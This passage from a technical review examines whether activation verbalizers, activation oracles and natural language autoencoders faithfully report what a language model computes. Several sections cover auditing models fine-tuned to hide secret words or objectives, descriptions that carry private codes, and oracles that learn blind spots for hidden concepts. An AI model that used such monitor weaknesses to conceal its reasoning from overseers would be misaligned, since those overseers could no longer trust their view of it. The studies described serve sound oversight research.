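| Facts that fit the names | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled facts | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Invented names and facts | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT scored twice as high as the text-only baseline in the first row, but the second row shows that it was relying on the names. When the name no longer suggested the country, LIT was almost always wrong. Millicent Li and colleagues also compared its answers about the shuffled target with the original facts, and 94 percent of the countries matched. For example, LIT placed Mohammad Aziz in Pakistan even though the target had learned that he was from France.

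Anchoring in a verbalizer would look like this, but the result could have another cause. Before its extra training, the target had also learned which names are common in which countries. Its activation for "Mohammad Aziz" may still have indicated Pakistan. If so, LIT correctly reported an association in the target, but not the one the question asked for. Because the two models had the same original training, the experiment can't show which one the stereotype came from.

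Repeated guessing accounts for most of Patchscopes' apparently better results on two questions with shuffled facts. It named the right sport for 24 percent of people and the right board game for 27 percent, but it had 32 tries. A text-only model asked the same question 32 times, with any correct answer counted, scored 19 percent on both.

In the fantasy version, the target had learned the invented facts reasonably well, completing 86 percent of countries and 50 percent of board games correctly when prompted in text. But the verbalizer may have scored zero because reporting those facts required it to write words it had never seen, such as "Zephyrball". It could fail at that even if it had no preference for its own knowledge.

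### Does teaching the verbalizer the same facts help?

To give the verbalizer these words, Millicent Li and colleagues made a larger fantasy dataset of 200 people with at most ten possible values for each attribute. The target learned about all 200. The verbalizer learned about 160 of them before its LatentQA training, and the test used the other 40.

In a second test, the verbalizer had the fantasy training, but the target was an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on these people. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in both tests. The last column shows results for a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations of the target that had learned the facts.

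| Attribute | LIT, target knows the facts | LIT, target doesn't | Patchscopes, target knows the facts | Patchscopes, target doesn't | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 20 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 18 |
| Food | 25 | 45 | 35 | 38 | 38 |
| Drink | 33 | 28 | 33 | 34 | 30 |
| Music | 23 | 23 | 47 | 42 | 20 |
| Sport | 15 | 26 | 34 | 35 | 25 |
| Board game | 28 | 28 | 43 | 50 | 20 |

Millicent Li and colleagues think success depends on knowledge that the two models share, because the scores rose from zero once the verbalizer had been trained on the same data. They also conclude that the verbalizer reported its own knowledge when the target knew nothing, because a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero in that case.

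Guessing explains at least part of these results. With ten equally common values, a random guess is right 10 percent of the time. If some values are more common than others, always naming the most common one does better. For example, if a quarter of the people like the same food, always naming that food is right 25 percent of the time. The study doesn't report how common each value is or include a guessing baseline for these two tests. With only 40 people in the first test, a guesser with a true success rate of 10 percent could also reach almost 20 percent by luck.

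The Patchscopes scores are even less informative. With ten equally common values, 32 independent guesses would include the right one 97 percent of the time. Patchscopes scored roughly 40 percent, so its 32 answers must have included many repeats. If they named only four different values, one would be right about 40 percent of the time by chance.

Chance also weakens the claim that the verbalizer reported particular facts it had memorised. In the first test, it had never learned about the 40 people in question, only which foods and sports exist in their world. In the second test, the researchers say the verbalizer knew the names. When they prompted it in text before its LatentQA training, it got 66 to 97 percent right on every attribute except country, but LIT averaged only 27 percent. A verbalizer that recognised the names and recalled the facts should have scored much higher.

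Comparing the tests is safer, since guessing affects both. LIT averaged 24 percent when the target knew the facts and 27 percent when it didn't. Patchscopes averaged 35 and 37 percent, respectively, so the target's knowledge made no visible difference with either method.

But the verbalizers may not be entirely at fault. The probe, which had no knowledge of its own, averaged 25 percent, about the same as LIT. Perhaps reading "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't bring his favourite sport into the target's activations at the layer the researchers examined.

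Another experiment avoids the problem of many tries by allowing Patchscopes only one answer per activation. A verbalizer that didn't know the shuffled facts was right 1 to 3 percent of the time when the target didn't know them either, and 2 to 3 percent when the target did. When both models knew them, the score rose to 31 to 35 percent in the first seven layers. However, putting an activation into the same layer of an identical model is much like letting the target continue running, so we can't tell from this result which model supplied the facts.

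The wording of a question can also influence a verbalizer's answer, so an investigator may mistake their own assumption for a finding. For the text about the New Zealand coin, Millicent Li and colleagues added a false hint that the currency must be the shekel, and LIT answered that it was. When they suggested the forint but added that they weren't sure, LIT's answer corrected the hint to the New Zealand dollar. Across the benchmark, false hints lowered LIT's accuracy considerably more than harmless rewording did.

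### Activation oracles can recover some of a target's secrets

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) replied to these results in *Activation Oracles*. An activation oracle is a LatentQA verbalizer with broader training, meant to answer any question about an activation. They trained theirs on about a million examples, including questions about system prompts, yes-or-no questions about texts, and 600,000 exercises in predicting the tokens just before or after an activation.

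Instead of replacing the oracle's own activation h, they added the target's activation v to it, after the second layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The added vector has the same length as h and the same direction as v. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 2), its direction is (0, 1), so the result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). Replacing v with a much longer activation in the same direction, such as (0, 20), would give the same result.

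The main test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle had never seen activations from a fine-tuned model. It named the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. The prompts didn't contain the word, so the oracle could not have found it by reconstructing them. An oracle that ignored the activations would give the same answers whatever the secret word was, and could be right at most 5 percent of the time.

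So a verbalizer can report something the target knows that isn't in the input. Twenty-one percent is still low, but the oracle's own knowledge doesn't easily explain it.

Another test subtracts out much of the input's influence. The researchers ran a model and its fine-tuned version on the same harmless request for a joke, and gave the oracle only the difference between their activations. An agent using the oracle's descriptions could usually identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. It did about as well as an agent using an existing method designed for such differences. The agent could also question both models, so its success can't be credited to the oracle alone.

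Karvonen and colleagues then built their own version of PersonaQA, since the original wasn't public, and used only shuffled facts. Shuffled facts are good for testing whether the oracle reads the target, because a guess based on a name's stereotype would be wrong, and the right answers are still ordinary words that the oracle can write.

The open models' accuracy rose from about 5 percent without training to about 14 percent with full training, and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. Many of the values belonged to three to five of the 100 people, so a random guess at one of those would be right 3 to 5 percent of the time. By that standard, 14 percent is a real but small improvement. In the original study, LIT had averaged 3.5 percent on the shuffled facts.

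The gap between 3.5 and 14 percent could have several causes, because the studies differ in more than the verbalizer's training.

| | Original PersonaQA test of LIT | Test of activation oracles |
|---|---|---|
| People in the dataset | 72 | 100 |
| Training of the verbalizer | LatentQA only | LatentQA, yes-or-no questions and nearby tokens |
| Layers tested | Average over layers 1 to 15 | One layer, halfway through the target |
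| Form of the question | "The favorite food of x" | "What is this person's favorite food?" |

The layers may matter a lot. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles did much worse on other tasks when given activations from the first tenth of the target's layers, and the average over layers 1 to 15 includes those layers. Their open models improved with broader training, so training probably matters too. For Claude, though, every version of the training gave about the same score.

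The targets' own knowledge was also fragile. They correctly answered more than 80 percent of open questions about the people, but only about 55 percent of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50. The facts may therefore be hard to find in the activations. Oddly, for Llama and Qwen, the oracles did better than the targets on yes-or-no questions. An oracle's failure to name a fact is weak evidence that the activation lacks it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether an oracle can put it into words.

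These results contradict the original study less than they first seem to. They show that a better-trained verbalizer sometimes reports information that only the target has, but not that most of its answers rely on such information. Karvonen and colleagues also left out the fantasy version, so nobody has shown that an oracle can report a word it has never seen.

### Text inversion and hallucination in newer oracles

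Secret words are unusual because the right answer is nowhere in the text. In most practical uses, an investigator wants to know what a model was thinking while it worked on a problem, and the text may contain much of the answer.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the released Qwen3 oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made things up when pushed to be specific. Many apparent successes could be text inversion, since most of an oracle's training is predicting tokens near the activation. The oracle is also a capable language model and may sometimes answer from its own knowledge.

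To reduce these problems, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues changed the training questions in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). They had another language model split a target's written reasoning in two and ask a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on that part. In principle, an oracle trained this way gains less from recovering nearby text.

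They also used activations from five neighbouring layers, added them more strongly, and trained the oracle on text the target had generated. The complete recipe raised the average score on their tests, where 0 is chance, from 0.244 to 0.435, while the new questions alone raised it to 0.310. A combined score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8 to 84.6 percent. Answers also became more specific, which at first made hallucinations more frequent, presumably because specific claims are easier to get wrong than vague ones.

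Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains marginal and say the oracles still hallucinate often. Giving the oracles activations from more tokens helps, probably because a single activation rarely contains all the information needed to answer.

One of their tests directly addresses text inversion by giving the oracle activations from the same tokens in two different contexts. If the oracle relies only on those tokens, its answers should be the same, so a meaningful difference suggests that it has used something else in the activations. That could still be information about the earlier text, since attention brings such information forward.

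The most direct comparison would be with a model trained on the same questions but given all the preceding text instead of activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in the project, and the text-only model performed about as well as the oracle. They don't consider this strong evidence. If the result held on every task, an oracle would be no better than reading the text for monitoring a model. The oracle could still show whether a particular activation contains a piece of information, or help compare a model with its fine-tuned version.

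At least one small result goes in the other direction. When asked why Qwen3-8B was about to change its line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 with activations from the last 50 tokens, which was better than Qwen3-8B itself did with the full text. The oracle scored 1.26 with only the last activation.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) makes text inversion visible by separating it from question answering. The method first reconstructs a text from an activation without access to any question, and a separate model then answers questions given only that text. The question therefore can't influence the reconstruction, and an investigator can read the text the second model was given. But that model could still fill gaps from its own knowledge, so the method only partly separates what came from the activation from what the explainer already knew.

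### Giving the oracle a list of possible answers

So far, the verbalizer's own knowledge has mostly been a nuisance, but an investigator can also give an oracle useful knowledge by telling it the possible answers.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested this with 20 secret words and four oracles. Each oracle either wrote its answer freely or had to choose from a list of the 20 words. In the second case, the experimenters calculated the probability that the oracle would write each listed word, w, and turned these into a confidence:

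confidence in w = p(w) / (sum of p over all listed words).

The word with the highest confidence became the answer. For free text, one good way to measure confidence was to sample 20 answers and calculate the share that gave the most common word.

The table compares these two methods, with 6,000 samples for each oracle. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so an oracle that is 80 percent confident and right 70 percent of the time has a gap of 10 points. Separation is the chance that a correct answer gets more confidence than an incorrect one, so 50 percent means confidence is no better than guessing at telling them apart.

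| Oracle | Accuracy, free text | Accuracy, list | Calibration error, free text | Calibration error, list | Separation, free text | Separation, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 65% | 5.7 | 7.8 | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 14.7 | 8.0 | 85% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 17.7 | 9.0 | 72% | 92% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 13.4 | 13.1 | 89% | 96% |

The list made every oracle more accurate and made its confidence better at picking out correct answers. It clearly reduced calibration error for two oracles, made almost no difference for one, and increased it slightly for Qwen3-8B. For each oracle, some other way of measuring confidence had a lower calibration error, but which one varied by oracle.

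Luck from having fewer options can't alone explain the improvement. The list was the same for every target, so guessing from it would be right only 5 percent of the time. Almost all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words and instead gave generic ones such as "secret" or "password", often copied from the question. On those same samples, the oracles picked the right word from the list 32 to 48 percent of the time. They had evidently obtained information from the activations that their written answers didn't contain.

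Bauer and colleagues found something similar with yes-or-no questions. An oracle asked to detect flattery nearly always answered "No", so its accuracy was 50 percent. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability when the target was flattering the user, with a separation of 83 percent, so its default answer had hidden a useful signal.

Asking the oracle how confident it is doesn't help identify correct answers. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and on Qwen3.6-27B the stated confidence was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones. Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree works better. In a test by Bauer and colleagues, an oracle named the secret word correctly 46.6 percent of the time. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3 percent were right, but only 19.4 percent of cases met that threshold.

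These results all come from lists that include the true answer. Torrielli and colleagues didn't test lists that omit it. With such a list, the formula would still make the oracle choose a listed word, so its answer would always be wrong, and its confidences would still add up to 100 percent.

In an invented example, the secret word is "moon". The oracle gives most of its probability to generic words such as "secret", so the three listed words get only small probabilities.

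| Word | Probability of writing it | Confidence with "moon" listed | Confidence without "moon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| moon | 0.020 | 80% | not listed |
| ship | 0.004 | 16% | 80% |
| snow | 0.001 | 4% | 20% |

With the full list, the oracle picks the right word, "moon", with 80 percent confidence. If "moon" is left off, it picks "ship" with the same confidence, so the investigator can't tell from the answer that anything is wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the list gives any word not on it prior odds of zero, and no evidence from the activations can raise them.

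This matters because an investigator looking for a hidden objective often doesn't know what the possibilities are. Torrielli and colleagues call this the hardest case and the most important one for auditing. A free-text answer at least lets the oracle name something unexpected. A low total probability for the listed words might also be a sign that the right answer is missing, since the total falls from 0.025 to 0.005 in the example. But the total would also be low whenever the oracle gives most of its probability to generic words, even with the right answer on the list, so an investigator would first have to learn what total is normal for that oracle.

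## Do an explainer's starting assumptions survive its training?

A verbalizer learns what a description of an activation looks like from its first training examples, which can also contain assumptions. An activation oracle then trains on questions that researchers can already answer, whereas a natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, does most of its training without any answers. In principle, the autoencoder could therefore unlearn mistaken assumptions from its first examples.

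### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) adapts two copies of the target. The verbalizer describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explains why the reconstructor is needed. Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly, but it is easy to check whether the description is enough to rebuild the activation.

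Each round of training has four steps.

1. Run the target on a text and save the activation h of one token at one layer, scaled to a length of 1. For the Claude models, this layer was usually about two-thirds of the way through.
2. Put h into the verbalizer's prompt where a word's embedding would go, and sample descriptions z.
3. Give each description to the reconstructor, which outputs a vector AR(z).
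4. Adjust the reconstructor so that AR(z) moves closer to h. Use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that gave the smallest errors.

Both models therefore work to reduce the same loss,

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where E is the average over activations and descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

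FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each to the average is 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28) for the first and (0.28, 0.96) for the second, each squared error is 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is then 1 − 0.08 / 0.5 = 0.84. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

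Nothing in the loss requires the description to be true, or even readable.

### The warm start

This training can't start from two plain copies of the target. The verbalizer has never received a late-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen descriptions it already sometimes produces. In some early runs without preparation, the text became garbled while the FVE went up.

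Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. One passage, about the arrest of Korean officials in 1519, broke off at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude answered that the dynasty's name had to be completed and that the formal historical style would continue. The verbalizer then learned to write such summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to reconstruct the activations from the summaries. The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

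Claude never saw an activation, so its summaries are guesses based on the text. The researchers say the prompt "deliberately leads the witness", because it asks Claude to imagine what a language model must be thinking. It also requires the last feature to describe the end of the text. The verbalizer therefore starts with the built-in assumption that an activation in its target holds a handful of features that help to predict the next token.

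Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. Claude's style of short paragraphs with bold topic headings lasts through the rest of training, and a training penalty encourages this. Šekrst and Geld (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the penalty grows as the verbalizer's choice of words moves away from what it was after the warm start.

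*Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) describes a similar system, developed independently, with a different warm start. Its verbalizer first learned to answer questions about activations and to predict nearby tokens, and its later descriptions were mostly guesses at the surrounding text. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, it described Sarah giving away marbles. It was also close to chance at identifying the language of a text. Chalnev suspected the cause was training only on English, and a version trained on multilingual text reached an accuracy of 78.5 to 85.5 percent. Chalnev expects the later training to reinforce whatever the verbalizer starts out doing, but the two systems differ in too many other ways for a comparison to test this.

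### Training on altered summaries

In July 2026, two researchers ran a more controlled test. They trained several autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, changing only Claude's summaries.

The same sentence was first added to every summary: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with this sentence. The sentence disappeared completely within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the total.

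Next they asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into every summary so that it would be hard to remove. For example, one summary compared the momentum of an unfinished list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9 percent of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6 percent did. At the end, 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned Carthage, including one about Carthage College, and neither expressed any affection for it.

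In the third version, Claude had to write statements that were related to the text but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and score each claim for truth, with partial credit.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
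|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

"True" here means true of the text the target was reading. The researchers call such claims "plausible", because a claim can be true of the text without describing what the target computed.

The autoencoder that started with false assumptions nearly caught up with the normal one in reconstruction, but 99.3 percent of its claims remained implausible. Training made it slightly more truthful and made the normal one much less truthful. The normal one still made about eleven times as many true claims, even though their FVEs were almost equal.

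The researchers tested one small, fairly old model and used 20,000 documents, whereas Anthropic's configuration used 100,000. More training might have corrected more of the false claims, but there is little reason to expect this, because the normal autoencoder's output became less truthful as its FVE rose.

### Why Carthage disappeared and the false claims did not

The descriptions could be at most 150 tokens long. A sentence that is the same for every activation uses up some of those tokens without helping the reconstructor identify which activation to rebuild. Replacing it with words that vary with the activation lowers the reconstruction error, so training removes it.

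A false claim can vary with the activation. In this invented example, three verbalizers describe the same three texts.

| Text | True description | False but consistent description | Constant description |
|---|---|---|---|
| An article on greyhounds | "about dogs" | "about baking" | "Carthage must be destroyed" |
| A bread recipe | "about baking" | "about tennis" | "Carthage must be destroyed" |
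| A report from Wimbledon | "about tennis" | "about dogs" | "Carthage must be destroyed" |

A reconstructor trained with the second verbalizer learns to map "baking" to the greyhound activation, and it can rebuild all three activations as well as a reconstructor trained on the true descriptions. A reconstructor trained with the constant description can do no better than return the average activation, which gives an FVE of 0.

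Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this in general. Let σ be any one-to-one relabelling of texts, and AV the verbalizer. If the verbalizer's output goes through σ and the reconstructor first undoes σ, then

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV.

Relabelling the text doesn't change the rebuilt activations, so it doesn't change any score that depends only on them. But a person who reads the relabelled text at face value will believe different things. A high score therefore can't guarantee that the text is true, though accurate reconstruction and true text may still be correlated in the autoencoders that training produces.

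The false-start autoencoder is not a pure relabelling of the normal one, so it may have reached 0.68 in another way. Claude usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when it had to lie about everything else. In a quick side experiment, the researchers kept only the last paragraph of Claude's normal summaries, which describes the final token, and still reached an FVE of 0.67. A few true words about the final token may therefore account for most of the 0.68. But if the rest carried no information, training would probably have removed it, as it did Carthage. Some of the false claims were probably useful to the reconstructor.

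Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested for such dependence by changing one specific claim at a time in descriptions from Anthropic's released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. It got noticeably worse for only about 2 percent of 1,517 claims, though the real share is probably higher because the test is not very sensitive. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when he masked the content words, which suggests that it relies much more on the gist of a description than on the details.

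Dingeto found outright codes, in which false wording carried a meaning that only the verbalizer and its reconstructor shared. He used a toy setting where every text came from a template and he knew the true content of each activation. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer used some false wording that the reconstructor relied on. When he substituted a reconstructor that had not been trained on this verbalizer's output, the share of false claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their effect.

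The large autoencoders show less sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. This rules out codes that depend on exact wording, but not codes made of false content, because a good French translation of "Sarah gave away marbles" still mentions Sarah and marbles. Denamganaï used a reconstructor from one model family to score descriptions written for another. The outside reconstructor did no worse than the verbalizer's own partner for Qwen, but somewhat worse for Gemma.

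### Picking out an activation or describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests only whether a description picks out the right activation. They imagine a description made up of a list of apologetic words that the activation responds to, such as "sorry", and an explanation that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The list alone may be enough to locate the activation. If so, replacing the explanation with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

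There is some evidence that true claims help reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims about the text from descriptions. Deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that one would expect this order if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the right topic, since true claims are usually the closest. Both trends were noisy, and neither concerned claims about what the model was thinking.

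An experiment on rhyme is better evidence for claims of that kind. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the autoencoder's description mentioned a rabbit, which suggested a planned rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit and related words in the description to fit a mouse, rebuilt the activation from each version, and added the difference to the target's activation. About half the time, the target then ended the couplet with a rhyme that fit the mouse version, usually "mouse" or "house".

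So a check on the target, not the reconstruction score, showed that the description had picked out something that affects the target's output. The case was favourable, though, because the warm start had trained the verbalizer to report what a model expects to come next, which includes a planned rhyme.

Denamganaï tested a less favourable case, in which the prompt contained a hint that might have caused the target's answer. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. The warm start may be part of the reason, since Claude's summaries describe texts and expected continuations, not the causes of an answer. Nobody has tested this by changing the summaries.

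The descriptions are a poor guide to detail even for facts about the text. Denamganaï asked a judge model to tell a true account of a conversation from eight altered ones, which might, for example, replace "trademark" with "copyright". Scores were scaled so that 0 percent was the judge's score with unrelated evidence and 100 percent was a perfect score. The judge scored 12 percent with the autoencoder's descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B, about 25 percent with those for Gemma-3-12B, and 92 to 100 percent with the conversation itself. Automated readers of the Qwen descriptions did much better, at 58 to 74 percent, when they only had to tell which conversation an account came from.

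### How common is confabulation?

A confabulation is a specific, false claim that the explainer did not read from the target. Researchers usually check only whether the text supports a claim.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims. Haiku rated 64 percent of claims about themes as right, 28 percent of claims about named entities, and 24 percent of claims about details. For the passage on Korean history, a description might get the dynasty right but name a historical source that the text never mentions.

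These figures are far better than the 7.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, although the Opus autoencoder had a lower FVE (0.61 compared with 0.70). A more capable verbalizer may make fewer mistakes. However, the two studies used different judges, texts and ways of dividing descriptions into claims, so the size of the gap means little.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, applied one procedure to several models. Their judge marked each claim as supported by the text, contradicted by it, or neither. In four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, 76 to 93 percent of claims were contradicted or unsupported. The autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B had the highest rate, 92.6 percent, which is close to the rate for the normal autoencoder in the altered-summary experiment.

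The same descriptions were still useful. A judge that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. For a text about a performer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description correctly stated that a sentence was giving someone's full real name, but then listed several invented names.

Lek and colleagues also retrained autoencoders for three open models and tracked them during training. As the FVE rose, so did the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects. The correlations between the FVE and an index of these two problems were 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so this doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the confabulation rate stayed roughly flat for the Claude models. No study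 here found that ordinary training clearly reduces confabulation after a normal warm start.

Anthropic reads descriptions for their themes and tries to confirm findings by other methods. Its researchers also give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, since those are more often true. This should filter out random inventions, but it would be less useful against an assumption from the warm start, which could appear at every token.

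### A different reward

Lek and colleagues propose a remedy, Flow-NLA, which changes the reconstructor's task. In the standard method, the reconstructor makes one guess at the activation. The best guess depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description, and some useful information doesn't change that average.

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out up and down. But right and left average to (0, 0), the same as all four directions, so the description can't improve the best single guess and gets no credit.

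In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and it has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, the word "horizontal" is enough for the reconstructor to choose right, so the description earns a reward.

The table compares the standard method with Flow-NLA on the same targets. A judge is given only the description. The classification column gives the judge's accuracy on questions about the text, and the behaviour column gives its score for predicting whether the target answers, refuses or asks for clarification.

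| Target | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification, standard / Flow-NLA | Behaviour, standard / Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7 / 80.3 | 74.9 / 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2 / 83.8 | 82.4 / 84.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5 / 78.4 | 73.6 / 69.6 |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims on every target and lost little usefulness, apart from a drop of four points in predicting Apertus's behaviour. But most of its claims were still unsupported. Its main benefit was keeping unsupported claims near or below their level after the warm start, while they grew under the standard method. The new reward still doesn't check claims against anything, and the relabelling argument seems to apply to it too, because a reconstructor could undo a relabelling before removing the noise. Lek and colleagues acknowledge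 that the new reward may reinforce unsupported wording.

Dingeto takes the more drastic approach of training the target so that simple classifiers can read chosen facts from its activations. In the toy setting, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, verbalizers were right only 44 to 46 percent of the time, although classifiers could read the facts reliably. Someone must also choose the facts in advance, so this approach can't reveal anything unexpected.

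### Blind spots that training creates

Training can also give an explainer an assumption it didn't start with. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes activation oracles that were each trained on a model that had learned to hide a particular concept. Such an oracle was often worse at naming that concept than both an oracle trained on the original model and oracles trained on models that hid other concepts. It could often still name other concepts.

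Simple classifiers could still find the concept inside the oracle, so the oracle had the information but failed to put it into words. The effect was strong for models that gave clues about their secret and much smaller for models that refused to discuss it. All of these models were versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, so the effect may not hold for others.

The Carthage experiment suggests a possible reason. A concept present in every training activation doesn't help the oracle distinguish one right answer from another, so the oracle may learn to ignore it. An investigator who trained an explainer on a suspicious model to make it an expert on that model could then end up with one that overlooks what makes the model suspicious.

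One way around this is to use an explainer trained on the original model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) found that an autoencoder can describe lightly fine-tuned versions of its target without retraining. Reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model tested. Given the difference between the activations of a model hiding a secret word and those of the original, the autoencoder produced descriptions that revealed the word for most of the models. Further training on such differences improved the results on models not used in that training, possibly because the secret word differed from model to model, so naming it improved the reconstruction.

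## Do experiments correct an explainer's wrong first guess about a neuron or feature?

An agent can test its first guess against the target, which a one-shot explainer can't do. It usually works in a loop.

1. Propose one or more labels, often after looking at inputs that activate the unit.
2. Write or generate new inputs for which the label predicts a high or low activation.
3. Run them through the target and read the unit's activations.
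4. Keep, revise or drop the label, then test again.

The agent's choice of inputs largely determines whether the loop corrects a wrong guess. Suppose again that the label is "days of the week" and the agent can test "Tuesday", which the label covers, or "Paris", which it doesn't.

| What the feature responds to | The label is | Test with "Tuesday" | Test with "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the word "Monday" | Too broad | No activation, so the label is wrong | No activation, as predicted |
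| All words with a capital letter | Too narrow | Activation, as predicted | Activation, so the label is wrong |

Tests like "Tuesday" can show that a label is too broad but not that it is too narrow. OpenAI reported in 2023 that simulator scores rose when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples to its labels, saw the activations, and revised the labels.

### Functions with known answers

Nobody knows the true label of a real neuron, so it is hard to tell whether an agent's label is right. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 functions with known descriptions and tests whether agents can work out what each one does. Some are formulas or operations on strings. Others imitate a module that recalls facts, such as countries' capitals, or a neuron that responds to a concept.

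For each imitation neuron, the language model Vicuna-13B judges whether a word is related to a concept. The neuron's activation is p₁ / (p₀ + p₁), where p₁ is the probability that Vicuna answers "related" and p₀ the probability that it answers "unrelated". Activations averaged 0.85 for words that people had linked to the concept and 0.08 for unrelated words.

The table follows GPT-4 as it investigated a function for "road transport".

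| Words tested | Activations | GPT-4's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog, fish, tree, car, house | car 0.98, others near 0 | No pattern yet |
| love, hate, happiness, sadness, bicycle, airplane | bicycle 0.41, others near 0 | Transport |
| train, bus, boat and five others | bus 0.98, train 0.13, others near 0 | Ground transport |
| motorcycle, scooter, helicopter, submarine, spaceship | motorcycle 0.95, scooter 0.54, others low | Ground transport vehicles |

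GPT-4 guessed "transport" even though "airplane" had just scored near zero. Testing "boat", which the guess covered, helped it narrow the label. The final label is still slightly too broad, because trains run on the ground and "train" scored only 0.13. The last round included no word, such as "tram", that might have separated ground transport from road transport.

Good experiments don't guarantee a good description either. In another case, GPT-4 tested a curve at every whole number from −50 to 50. The output was 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, so the curve falls steeply around 6. But GPT-4 wrote that the curve falls between −6 and 0 and stays at 0.7 after that, which contradicts its own data.

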